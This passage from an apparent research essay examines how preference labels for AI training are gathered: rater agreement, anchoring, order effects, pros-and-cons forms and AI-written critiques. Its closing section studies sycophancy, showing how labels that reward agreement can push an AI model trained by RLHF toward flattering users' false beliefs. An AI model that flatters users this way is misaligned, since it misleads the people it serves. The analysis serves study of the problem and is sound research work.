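Consistency can mean agreement, which is how often different raters give the same label to the same pair, or test-retest consistency, which is how often one rater gives a pair the same label on a later occasion. Both differ from accuracy, which is how often raters pick the response that is better according to the developer's instructions. Developers mostly report agreement because it is the easiest to measure. It requires only a second rater, whereas accuracy requires a trusted answer.

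### How agreement can mislead

Suppose two raters are each right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent. Both are right on 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 58%. Two other raters always pick the longer response, so they agree on every pair and would give the same labels a month later. If the longer response is better in only half the pairs, half of their labels are wrong.

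The rate of agreement limits how accurate raters can be. If a pair has one right answer and two raters disagree, one of them must be wrong. Two raters who agree on 73% of pairs, a typical figure for the projects described below, disagree on 27%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 86.5%. If their errors are independent, their average accuracy is about 84%. If they share a bias, it could be far lower at the same rate of agreement.

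Listing considerations could move agreement and accuracy in opposite directions. If only 10% of raters choose Response B in the card debt case without listing considerations, two raters picked at random would agree 82% of the time, nearly always on the wrong answer. If listing raises B's share to 50%, accuracy rises by 40 percentage points but agreement falls to 50%. Agreement returns to 82% only when B's share reaches 90%. A developer who looked only at agreement would rate the 10% and 90% cases as equally good.

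Test-retest consistency isolates noise better than agreement between raters does, because differences in taste between people don't affect whether one rater gives the same label twice. But it doesn't detect any bias that the rater has both times.

### What the labelling projects reported

Several projects had raters do some work before choosing and published how often the raters agreed. The OpenAI projects among them are old (2020 to 2022), but they describe their procedures in unusual detail.

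The raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* wrote their interpretations of the summaries, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. In the training data, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. On one subset, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, but the margins of error overlap. The team found the interpretations helpful, based on experience and not on a measured gain in agreement.

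*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Those raters had to pass a screening test, which checked among other things whether their rankings matched the researchers'. A second group from the same suppliers didn't have to pass the test, yet its members agreed more often, 77.3% of the time.

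The *WebGPT* raters had the most to do. Their average comparison took about ten minutes, even though most steps were usually optional. Towards the end, the team made two intermediate comparisons compulsory, one on unsupported information and one on coherence. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time.

| Project | Work before the choice | Agreement between raters | Treatment of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
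| Summarization (2020) | Interpretation of each summary | 72% | Left out of the count |
| WebGPT (2021) | Sources, claims and partial comparisons, mostly optional | 73% | A tie against a preference counts as half an agreement |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Overall score and yes-or-no questions | 72.6% and 77.3% | Encouraged for responses of similar quality |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | Five aspect scores | Weighted kappa of 0.49 | Not allowed |

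An AI judge did the listing in *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models. GPT-4 wrote five key features for each prompt, then scored responses by how well they satisfied those features. Three people also compared a sample of 200 pairs, with no ties allowed. GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Labels in the older RewardBench matched people's choices on 74.8% of helpfulness pairs and 89.1% of harmlessness pairs. Zhou and colleagues attribute the 89.1% to easier pairs, in which one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies. Listing features first therefore gave the judge no visible advantage on helpfulness, though the two sets contain different pairs.

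More recent projects seem to focus more on explanations of a choice than on lists made before it. Raters for HelpSteer3 wrote their notes after choosing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. 44% of the dataset's annotations include a written explanation of the choice.

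Meta's team also treats disagreement differently. It prompted a model to write four responses that reflect different values, so a grieving person might see one answer that draws on religious faith and another that is secular. People with different beliefs should disagree about which is better. If listing considerations first made them agree, the labels would probably miss a real difference between them.

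### Why nobody can rank these figures

The projects in the table used different raters, pairs and counting rules. So although most of the percentages are close to 73%, this is only weak evidence that WebGPT's ten minutes of work achieved no more than the simpler procedures did.

The way ties are counted can alone change the agreement rate by more than 20 points. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of responses published by Anthropic. Two people labelled each pair and could say that neither response was better. They gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and opposite answers on 19%. On the other 22%, one had a preference and the other didn't. Their agreement would be 70% by WebGPT's rule, about 72% by the summarization rule, and 81% if a tie counts as agreeing with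 any answer.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports an even wider gap when people compared research ideas generated by AI systems. Two people gave exactly the same answer 44% of the time but avoided contradicting each other 90% of the time.

Agreement also depends heavily on how hard the pairs are. In the summarization project, researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model at a setting that makes its output more random, and about 80% of the time when a person wrote one summary and an early model wrote the other. A developer can therefore raise agreement just by choosing pairs with an obvious winner. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns against this because such pairs may teach a model only superficial features.

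The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This may be the most encouraging figure for supporters of listing, since people who discuss a choice have to state their reasons. But they also hear each other's reasons and can settle on a shared answer, which a rater filling in a form alone cannot do.

Correcting for chance agreement helps with some of these problems. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. With two equally common labels and no ties, chance agreement is 50%, so raters who agree 73% of the time have a kappa of 0.46.

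The correction for chance agreement stops being useful when nearly every answer is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators agreed on all 400 judgments of one question, but kappa was undefined. Both had given the same answer all 400 times, so chance agreement was also 100% and the formula divided by zero. The same problem could easily arise with the yes-or-no part of a list. If only 2% of responses give harmful advice, two raters who tick "no" every time will agree perfectly without reading anything.

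Filtering can inflate kappa too. Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.489 for the raw labels. They then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

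Those steps would produce a high kappa even from meaningless labels. If three raters per pair clicked at random on the same scale, which runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, the filters would discard about three-quarters of the pairs and leave a weighted kappa of roughly 0.8. With five raters, the two-point rule would discard nothing, because at least three of the five must favour the same response, and any three labels on one side of the scale are within two points of each other. Filtering may still produce better training data, but 0.489 is the measure of how well the raters agreed.

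One comparison is a little fairer because it uses the same prompts and responses. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) computes each rater's preference in the original HelpSteer2 data by subtracting one response's overall score from the other's, and finds a weighted kappa of 0.389. Raters' direct choices, made after scoring the aspects, had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Raters may therefore agree more when they choose directly than when their preference is computed from their scores. However, the two scales differ, which affects weighted kappa. Even the lower HelpSteer2 figure isn't unusually bad, since a second preference dataset had a kappa of only 0.268.

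### The missing trial

The obvious way to find out whether listing makes labels more consistent is to randomly assign half the raters of AI responses to list considerations before choosing, and the other half just to choose. No such trial is known, though a company may have run one privately.

WebGPT made the full procedure compulsory in only 10% of comparisons. If those comparisons were chosen at random, this was close to an accidental experiment on listing first, with the same raters in both conditions. The project collected 21,548 comparisons, so the compulsory group could have had about 2,000. But the published agreement rate covers both groups together.

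Splitting agreement by whether the full procedure was required might not have revealed much. The team measured agreement using about 100 tasks that every rater completed, and if the same rule applied to those, only about ten would have required the full procedure. Raters could also do the optional steps on the other tasks, which would shrink any difference between the two groups.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 73% to 78%, a trial would need nearly 1,200 pairs in each condition, with two labels per pair. That is about 4,600 labels, only roughly a fifth of what WebGPT collected. A careful design would need more because each rater labels many pairs.

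The nearest thing so far to a test of whether giving reasons improves test-retest consistency uses an AI judge. In *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), GPT-4.1 annotated the information in exchanges between users and AI service agents, twice with a requirement to give evidence and twice without. The kappa between the two runs was higher with the requirement on every criterion reported. It rose from 0.71 to 0.87 for "Constraint", but only from 0.931 to 0.936 for a criterion on which the judge was already very consistent.

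That result fits the finding that requiring excerpts raised agreement among people judging search results. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the judge was looking for information and did not have to weigh one response against another. Consistent labels can also be wrong, since a judge that finds the same misleading passage each time will repeat the same mistake.

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested a different change of procedure with human annotators, and their results show what a trial of listing could miss. The annotators labelled the same pairs of responses twice, at different times. In one version they chose the better response directly, and in the other they rated each response separately from one to five. The researchers then compared each person's ratings to see which response was higher.

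Agreement was almost the same in the two versions, with kappas of 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for separate ratings, but the labels often differed. One person's two answers matched exactly on only 60% of pairs, barely more than the 59% match between two different people who chose directly. One person's two answers were opposite on 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for answers from two people. The sets of pairs that people disagreed about most in each version overlapped by only about a quarter.

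Some of these changes must be ordinary inconsistency, since people labelled the pairs on different occasions. Even so, a developer who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the format made no difference. A trial of listing first could lead to the same mistake unless the developer also checks which labels changed and whether the new ones are better.

### How often raters contradict themselves

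People can be inconsistent even about what they would like to read. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 68% of the time. Not all of the other 32% were reversals, because participants sometimes moved to "about the same". But some may have remembered their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

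Participants stuck with 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones. With so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance, but HelpSteer3 data show a similar pattern. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) looks at pairs where all but one of the raters favour the same response, and finds that the remaining rater agrees more often when the others state stronger preferences. So if listing makes labels more consistent, it has the most room to do so on close calls.

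Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels are unstable because the rater has no real preference to report. In one example, a person saw the same exchange three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user says "Hello" and an assistant says hello back and offers to help. In other cases, people seem to form a preference on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later seemed evasive.

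Listing may affect the ratings of these two examples differently. A list can't give the rater a settled view about "Hello", though it may well produce a reason for whatever number they pick. For the Kanye answer, the effect may depend on the kind of list. In free text, the rater writes whatever comes to mind that day, so both the list and the rating may change from one day to the next. A fixed form brings up the same considerations every time, which should make the rating steadier, but partly because the developer has decided what the rater thinks about.

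Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistency makes the combined verdicts more permissive, rather than canceling out like ordinary noise.

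Another possible explanation is that removing inconsistent raters favours people who rate almost every prompt as harmful. Someone whose ratings nearly all fall between 90 and 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so they will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. A consistency test would similarly favour raters who always pick the longer response. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency can't account for the whole 18.6%.

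The researchers found that people's ratings of similar PluriHarms prompts differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. Not all of those differences are inconsistencies, because the researchers considered only three of the seven pairs of prompts equivalent, and a careful rater should have rated the prompts in the other four pairs differently. On the three equivalent pairs, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

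Raters judged single prompts, and the verdicts that flipped were majority verdicts, so the 18.6% figure doesn't carry over to choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. OpenAI's summarization team tried a similar filter, leaving out raters who agreed less with others, and found that it did not help. A developer who requires lists to identify and remove inconsistent raters may therefore gain less than expected.

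### Rereading and slow reading

Listing considerations would probably make raters reread the text and spend longer on it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read when they didn't have to make a list. They blurred the prompt and both responses so that participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The 300 participants judged ten pairs each. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement was low, at 0.25 on a measure similar to kappa.

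Participants reread at least one section in 54% of trials. People who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often. People who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word versus 315. Both groups read about the same share of the words.

Rereading may not be what makes labels more consistent, and slow reading may not be what makes them less so. A difficult pair can both slow all the raters down and make them disagree. The difference in speed is also small, at about 7%.

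The rereading may also differ from the kind a list would encourage. Participants reread the response they ended up choosing in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%, which looks more like confirming a favourite than searching for its faults. Raters who had to list a good and a bad point about each response would go back to both.

Participants also tended to skip the ends of responses, especially the ones they rejected. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts. Such questions would be a form of listing first if raters answered them before choosing. They would help when a decisive warning or mistake appears in the last paragraph. They might raise accuracy more than agreement, because raters who all stop reading at the same point can agree without having seen the warning or mistake.

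However, in experiments that Loran Nordgren and Ap Dijksterhuis published in 2009, deliberation made people's preferences less consistent. The researchers varied how much people deliberated, so the difficulty of the material is a less likely explanation than it is for the mouse-tracking data. The result also fits the poster study, in which writing reasons made people less likely to choose the same type of poster as each other.

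This is only moderate evidence against listing. Dijksterhuis's better-known claim about the benefits of distraction has replicated poorly, and deliberating in general differs from filling in a form with both responses on the screen. The finding is most worrying for a pair like the two messages about a friend's grief, where a rater who keeps thinking may give a different consideration the most weight each time. In the card debt case, raters who have noticed the 22% interest rate have less reason to change their minds, however long they think.

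## Whether listing reduces anchoring and order effects

What raters read first may affect whether they notice the 22% interest rate. Someone who starts with Response A and enjoys the congratulations may find Response B's warning merely unfriendly. Several experiments suggest that people can reduce this kind of bias by arguing against their first impression. But a list can also introduce its own bias, depending on which points come first, how many the developer requires and who writes them.

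### What can anchor a rater

The order of the responses is the most obvious candidate, though its effect on human raters looks small. Wang and colleagues found that their raters favoured the second response by about 5%. They suggest that it may have made a stronger impression because it was more recent, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses data with a random order, in which people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. (An even split could still hide individual raters who lean in opposite directions.)

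AI judges are more susceptible to order effects, and the direction of the bias varies. The same paper reports that three AI judges all favoured the second response, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve AI judges and found that they favoured the first response on average, most strongly when judging relevance.

A developer can correct for order effects without asking raters to list considerations, by randomizing which response appears first. Suppose 75% of raters prefer Response B, and that share rises five percentage points when B appears second and falls five when it appears first. B then gets 80% in one order and 70% in the other, which averages to 75% when each order is used equally often.

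Randomizing the order of the responses doesn't help when the anchor is part of a response. Response A opens with the congratulations wherever it appears on the screen, and raters tend to give too much weight to a response's opening. A label suggested by an AI model or the rater's own first impression can also act as an anchor.

Something a rater saw earlier can also affect their preferences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people watched a video of a simulated self-driving car behaving safely or unsafely, then compared 15 pairs of other clips. All of these clips showed legal driving, but the first video still affected which ones people preferred. This fits Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues around them.

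### Arguing against a number

Psychologists have mostly studied anchoring with numbers. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on. People who saw 65 then estimated 45% on average, and people who saw 10 estimated 25%.

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) explains anchoring by what the anchor brings to mind. To judge whether a number is too high, people first consider whether it might be right, which makes them think of facts that support it. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when they make their own estimate. In earlier research, neither offering a prize for accuracy nor warning people about anchoring had reduced it. The researchers expected people to do better if they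 had to think of facts that count against the anchor.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested whether thinking of counterarguments reduces anchoring in a study of 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter showed each expert a ten-year-old Opel and asked for an estimate of its value. He told some experts that he thought it should sell for 2,800 German marks, and told the others 5,000. Before half of the experts gave their estimates, he also said that a friend thought his price was wrong, and asked them for arguments against the price.

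| Price the experimenter suggested | Average estimate, no reasons | Average estimate after reasons against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

Giving contrary reasons cut the anchor's effect by two-thirds, though each average comes from only 15 people. The friend's opinion may also have swayed some experts by itself.

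Reducing anchoring didn't clearly make the estimates more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Measured against the 4,500 figure, experts who had heard the high price were less accurate after arguing against it.

In a second experiment, the researchers told 31 students that the numbers 20% and 80% came from a random procedure, rather than from a friend, and asked whether two political events were more or less likely than those numbers. Some students first listed three reasons why each event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and some listed none. Students who listed reasons for the events gave estimates about one standard deviation higher than those who listed reasons against them. This was a larger difference than the 0.65 standard deviations between estimates made with the high and low anchors.

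But listing reasons did not reliably shrink the difference between judgments made with the two anchors. The reasons apparently pushed judgments the other way without reducing the anchor's own effect. Mussweiler and colleagues accept that arguing against a bias that isn't there could therefore distort an accurate judgment.

### Arguing against a favourite

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, used a task much closer to a pros-and-cons form. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right. For another ten, they first listed in a table all the reasons they could find for and against each answer, and rated the strength of each reason.

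| | Chose directly | Listed reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 9.1 | 2.8 |

The fall in overconfidence is statistically significant, but the rise in correct answers is not. Lower confidence alone wouldn't change labels that record only which response the rater preferred.

The researchers then tested which part of the table had helped. Another 200 people chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons and then stated their confidence. Writing a reason for the chosen answer had no effect. Writing a reason against it made people's confidence match their accuracy more closely. Writing one of each produced no reliable improvement. In a minimal version of listing first, a further 44 people wrote one reason for each answer before choosing, but this did not help either.

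A neutral request for reasons therefore seems to help less than a request to argue against one's current view, unless the neutral list is thorough. People already think of reasons for the answer they favour. When Koriat and colleagues asked for reasons for and against, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one. Even among people who had filled in the whole table, confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for their chosen answer, and hardly at all with the strength of the first reason against it.

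A rater who likes Response A can do much the same on a pros-and-cons form by writing "could be more detailed" in the box for its faults. An instruction to make the best case for the other response is harder to dodge, though some people will. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people they had asked for contrary reasons because those people wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

Arguing against a favourite can also help people judge evidence. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, suggested that several biases arise because people don't think about possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. They tested whether considering the opposite helps in two experiments, one on how people evaluate new evidence about social issues and the other on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. Mussweiler and colleagues cite the results as a success for the approach.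 Reading two responses after forming a first impression is more like these tasks than like pricing a car, although the participants were judging what is true, not what they preferred.

When labelling preferences, raters can follow the instruction to argue against their favourite only if they already have one, but delaying the overall judgment is meant to keep them from forming one too early.

Whether the instruction improves labels also depends on how often raters' first choices are right. Suppose 75% are right, and arguing against their favourite makes raters abandon 40% of their wrong choices and 10% of their right ones. Accuracy rises by 10 points and falls by 7.5, ending at 77.5%. If they abandon only 20% of their wrong choices, it ends at 72.5%. Because there are three right first choices for every wrong one, the instruction improves accuracy only if raters are more than three times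 as likely to abandon a wrong choice as a right one.

That seems plausible for the card debt, where anyone trying to defend Response B will probably mention the interest. It seems less plausible for the message to a grieving friend, where a rater who rightly prefers the three plain sentences can easily argue for the longer guide and may persuade themselves that it's better.

Raters could instead write their considerations before they read either response. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, describe a 1982 study by Anderson that supports this idea. Participants saw data on whether firefighters who like risk do their job better, and explained the pattern. They later learned that the data were fictional, but still tended to believe the pattern was real. Explaining the opposite pattern weakened that belief without removing it. Describing both possible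 patterns before seeing any data worked equally well.

Before seeing either response, a rater could read the user's question about investing $5,000 and list what a good answer should cover. The responses can't influence that list. A rater who writes "deal with the 22% debt first" will probably notice that Response A doesn't. But listing won't help a rater who overlooks the debt in the question.

Litchfield and Fan also warn of a side effect. In their experiments, people had to explain why employees were stealing from a burger chain. Developing several explanations made them more willing to look for information before acting, but having several good ones could also make them feel they already had enough. A rater who has filled in every box may likewise feel finished without checking whether a claim is true.

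### Which points come first

Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed query theory to explain why people value the same object differently when selling it than when buying it. On this theory, people making a choice ask themselves a series of questions, starting with the reasons to keep what they already have. Answering the first question makes it harder to think of answers to the second, so the side considered first ends up with more support.

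In *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007) tested this with gift certificates. They told some participants they might receive a $50 Amazon certificate that day, and asked how much more they would want in exchange for waiting three months. They told others they might receive $75 in three months, and asked how much less they would accept to get it that day. One participant would receive a certificate, so people had a reason to state their real preferences.

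In the first experiment, 176 people typed their thoughts before they chose. Those who expected the certificate that day tended to start with reasons for taking it immediately, and those who expected it later tended to start with reasons for waiting. The first group also demanded much more than the second for the same three-month delay.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 112 people to list reasons for taking the certificate immediately and reasons for waiting, and varied which they listed first. The table converts the published averages into how much a $100 certificate due in three months was worth to people that day.

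| What people expected | Listed reasons to take it now first | Listed reasons to wait first |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate today | $73 | $80 |
| A certificate in three months | $83 | $89 |

Everyone answered the same two questions, but those who began with reasons to wait valued the later certificate $6 or $7 more. When people listed reasons in their natural order, the two groups were $16 apart ($73 and $89). When they listed them in the opposite order, the groups were $3 apart ($80 and $83), which could be chance. *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses* (Hardisty and Weber, 2011) later found that reversing the order also removed such differences for both gains and losses.

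These were preferences with no correct answer, unlike the car prices and the quiz questions, so this is some of the most relevant evidence on how a form's layout could affect labels. A form that starts with the left response's good points may favour that response. A developer can randomize which response the form covers first, just as with the order on the screen.

The effect of asking for good points before bad ones is harder to cancel, even if the form treats both responses alike. A rater who starts with good points has praised Response A's warmth, its best quality, before looking for what is missing. One who starts with faults may notice A's worst flaw, that it ignores the debt, while still undecided. For the grieving friend, starting with good points would favour the guide, which has more strengths that are easy to name. Randomizing the order of the boxes would turn some of this bias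 into noise, but the developer would still have to decide whether an even mix of the two orders gives the right balance.

The effect may be weaker for raters than for Weber's participants. The theory relies on earlier thoughts blocking later ones in memory, and raters can reread both responses on the screen. But rereading doesn't easily reveal an omission, such as the missing debt, because the rater has to think of what was left out.

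### How many points to ask for

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that listing ten contrary reasons helped less than listing a few. The study was about hindsight bias, people's tendency to think that an outcome they know about was predictable all along. The usual remedy is to think about how things could have turned out differently.

Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers told some students that the British had won, told an equal number that the Gurkhas had won, and didn't tell the rest the result. They asked some of the students who had heard a result to list two ways the other side could have won, and others to list ten. All 79 students then estimated how likely the reported result had been or, if they hadn't heard one, how likely one side was to win.

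| What students did | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Heard no result | 48% |
| Heard the result, listed nothing | 58% |
| Heard the result, listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Heard the result, listed ten alternatives | 68% |

Asking students for ten alternatives doubled their hindsight bias, from 10 points to 20. They listed about nine on average but found it hard, and they seem to have concluded that the other side could hardly have won. Asking for two may have helped a little, but the difference from listing nothing was not statistically significant. Asking for ten had also backfired in an earlier experiment with 56 students.

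A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports this explanation. Asking people for twelve thoughts about how a football game or an election could have ended differently again increased the bias, except among those who blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge.

A form that demands ten faults in Response A could backfire in the same way. A rater who writes "too enthusiastic" and "a bit short" and then gets stuck may decide that A must be good, without having thought of the debt. Faults really are harder to find in a better response, so difficulty can be a fair sign of quality. But it misleads raters who struggle because they know little about the subject, and those are the raters a developer would most like the list to help.

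Asking for one to three points per box therefore seems safer than setting a long quota. The students who argued about political events listed three reasons, which still moved their estimates in the intended direction. The backfire appeared with ten and twelve, and these experiments don't show where between three and ten it begins. Koriat's volunteers had to list every reason they could find but had no quota, and they listed about three per question across all four boxes. A developer could copy this by requiring one serious fault in each response and making further points optional.

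### When an AI model writes the list

If raters struggle to think of considerations, a developer could have an AI model list them instead, but the model's list may then anchor the raters' judgments.

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied four policy experts who labelled interviews about AI policy in India. For each paragraph, they chose which of 20 topics it covered. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels already visible, which the expert could change. Agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, averaged 0.44 when experts worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its suggestions, and it was higher with suggestions for all four interviews.

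The researchers conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. The suggestions must have had some influence, but some of it may have been helpful, because GPT-4 may have pointed out topics that an expert working alone would have missed. The study had no independent set of correct labels to check this against. It also can't show how often two unaided experts would have agreed, because only one expert labelled each interview without help.

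An earlier stage of the study is more like writing a list of considerations. Two experts drew up a list of topics using GPT-4's suggestions, and two worked without any. The first pair mostly merged or deleted suggested topics and added few of their own. When all four later agreed on a final list of 20, it included five that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. A rater who starts from an AI-written list may similarly weigh its points carefully but never ask what it leaves out.

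*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing arguments for both sides solves the problem, using 100 common-sense questions. People rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading an argument for it, an argument against it, or both. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, whether or not the answer was right. The study compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ones from other people who had seen no arguments.

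| Average plausibility rating | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions: right answer | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Social questions: wrong answer | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| General questions: right answer | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| General questions: wrong answer | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

When people saw both arguments, the effects didn't cancel out, and the difference between right and wrong answers shrank by about 45% on social questions and 25% on general ones. Right answers did worse even when people read only an argument for them, perhaps because defending something obvious makes it look doubtful.

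Some of the change may come from comparing different groups of raters. People also judged single answers, for plausibility rather than preference. Still, the result suggests a risk in balanced lists. If a model must produce two good and two bad points for every response, a bad response will get some praise and a good one some criticism, which will make the two look more alike than they are.

A critique that identifies a real flaw could work differently because raters can check it. They can verify "Response A never mentions the 22% debt" in seconds, whereas GPT-4o's arguments mostly described circumstances that might or might not apply, such as a bedroom being shared, which people couldn't check. In the search-relevance experiment by McDonnell's team, reviewers who saw the excerpt behind another worker's rating corrected most of the wrong ratings without making any of the right ones wrong.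 People wrote those ratings, and an AI model may be more persuasive than a person when it is wrong, but the experiment suggests that raters are less likely to be misled when they can see the evidence for a suggestion.

A developer using AI critiques could therefore have the model quote the passage it objects to, or name exactly what is missing. The critique could be shown only after raters have recorded their own considerations. Raters might then notice things the model missed, and the developer could see how often the critique changed their minds. Checking and correcting the model's points would take some extra effort.

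## Whether listing stops raters rewarding flattery

Praise can lead a rater to prefer a response even when it hasn't anchored them. A rater may read both responses about the card debt carefully and still choose Response A because it is kinder or because the plan seems sensible to them. How much a list could help here depends partly on how often real raters reward agreement when they shouldn't.

### How much labels reward agreement

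*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published helpfulness data. GPT-4 marked how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A formula based on these features predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

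Later studies also found small effects. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected responses in four datasets, including at least one, UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge. On 1,445 requests for advice from three of the datasets, 38% of preferred responses validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of rejected ones, and 58% avoided clear guidance, compared with 54%. In 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, the figures were 5% and 4% for validation, and 47% and 41% for avoiding guidance. Preferred responses were no more likely than rejected ones to accept the user's premise unchallenged, which is Response A's main fault.

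If whether one response to a request was validating did not depend on whether the other was, 38% against 33% would mean that raters chose the validating response about 55% of the time when only one was validating.

These comparisons treat all validation the same, although the user is sometimes right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader that also considered whether the user's claim was valid. The grader placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

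| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

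The researchers conclude that the pressure to agree is local and often strongest where agreement is warranted. This describes Anthropic's data fairly well, but it fits Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on pairs of responses, less well, because the gap there is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Some of these gaps may be based on little more than 100 comparisons, so the exact figures are uncertain.

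Even when raters correctly prefer responses that agree with valid claims, a reward model trained on many of those preferences may learn to reward agreement in general.

### How a small tilt grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a tilt. In the idealized version of RLHF they analyse, training changes the probability of each response like this:

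new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

Here r is the reward model's score for the response, and β is how hard the developer trains towards high scores. Take a prompt x in which the user holds a false belief, and let y be a response the model might give before this training. Under light training, agreement with the false belief becomes more common if

E[r(x, y) | y agrees] > E[r(x, y) | y corrects]

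The condition is that agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavier training, the comparison is between averages of exp(β × r), which gives the highest scores extra weight. A few flattering responses with very high scores can then raise the average for agreeing responses above the average for correcting ones.

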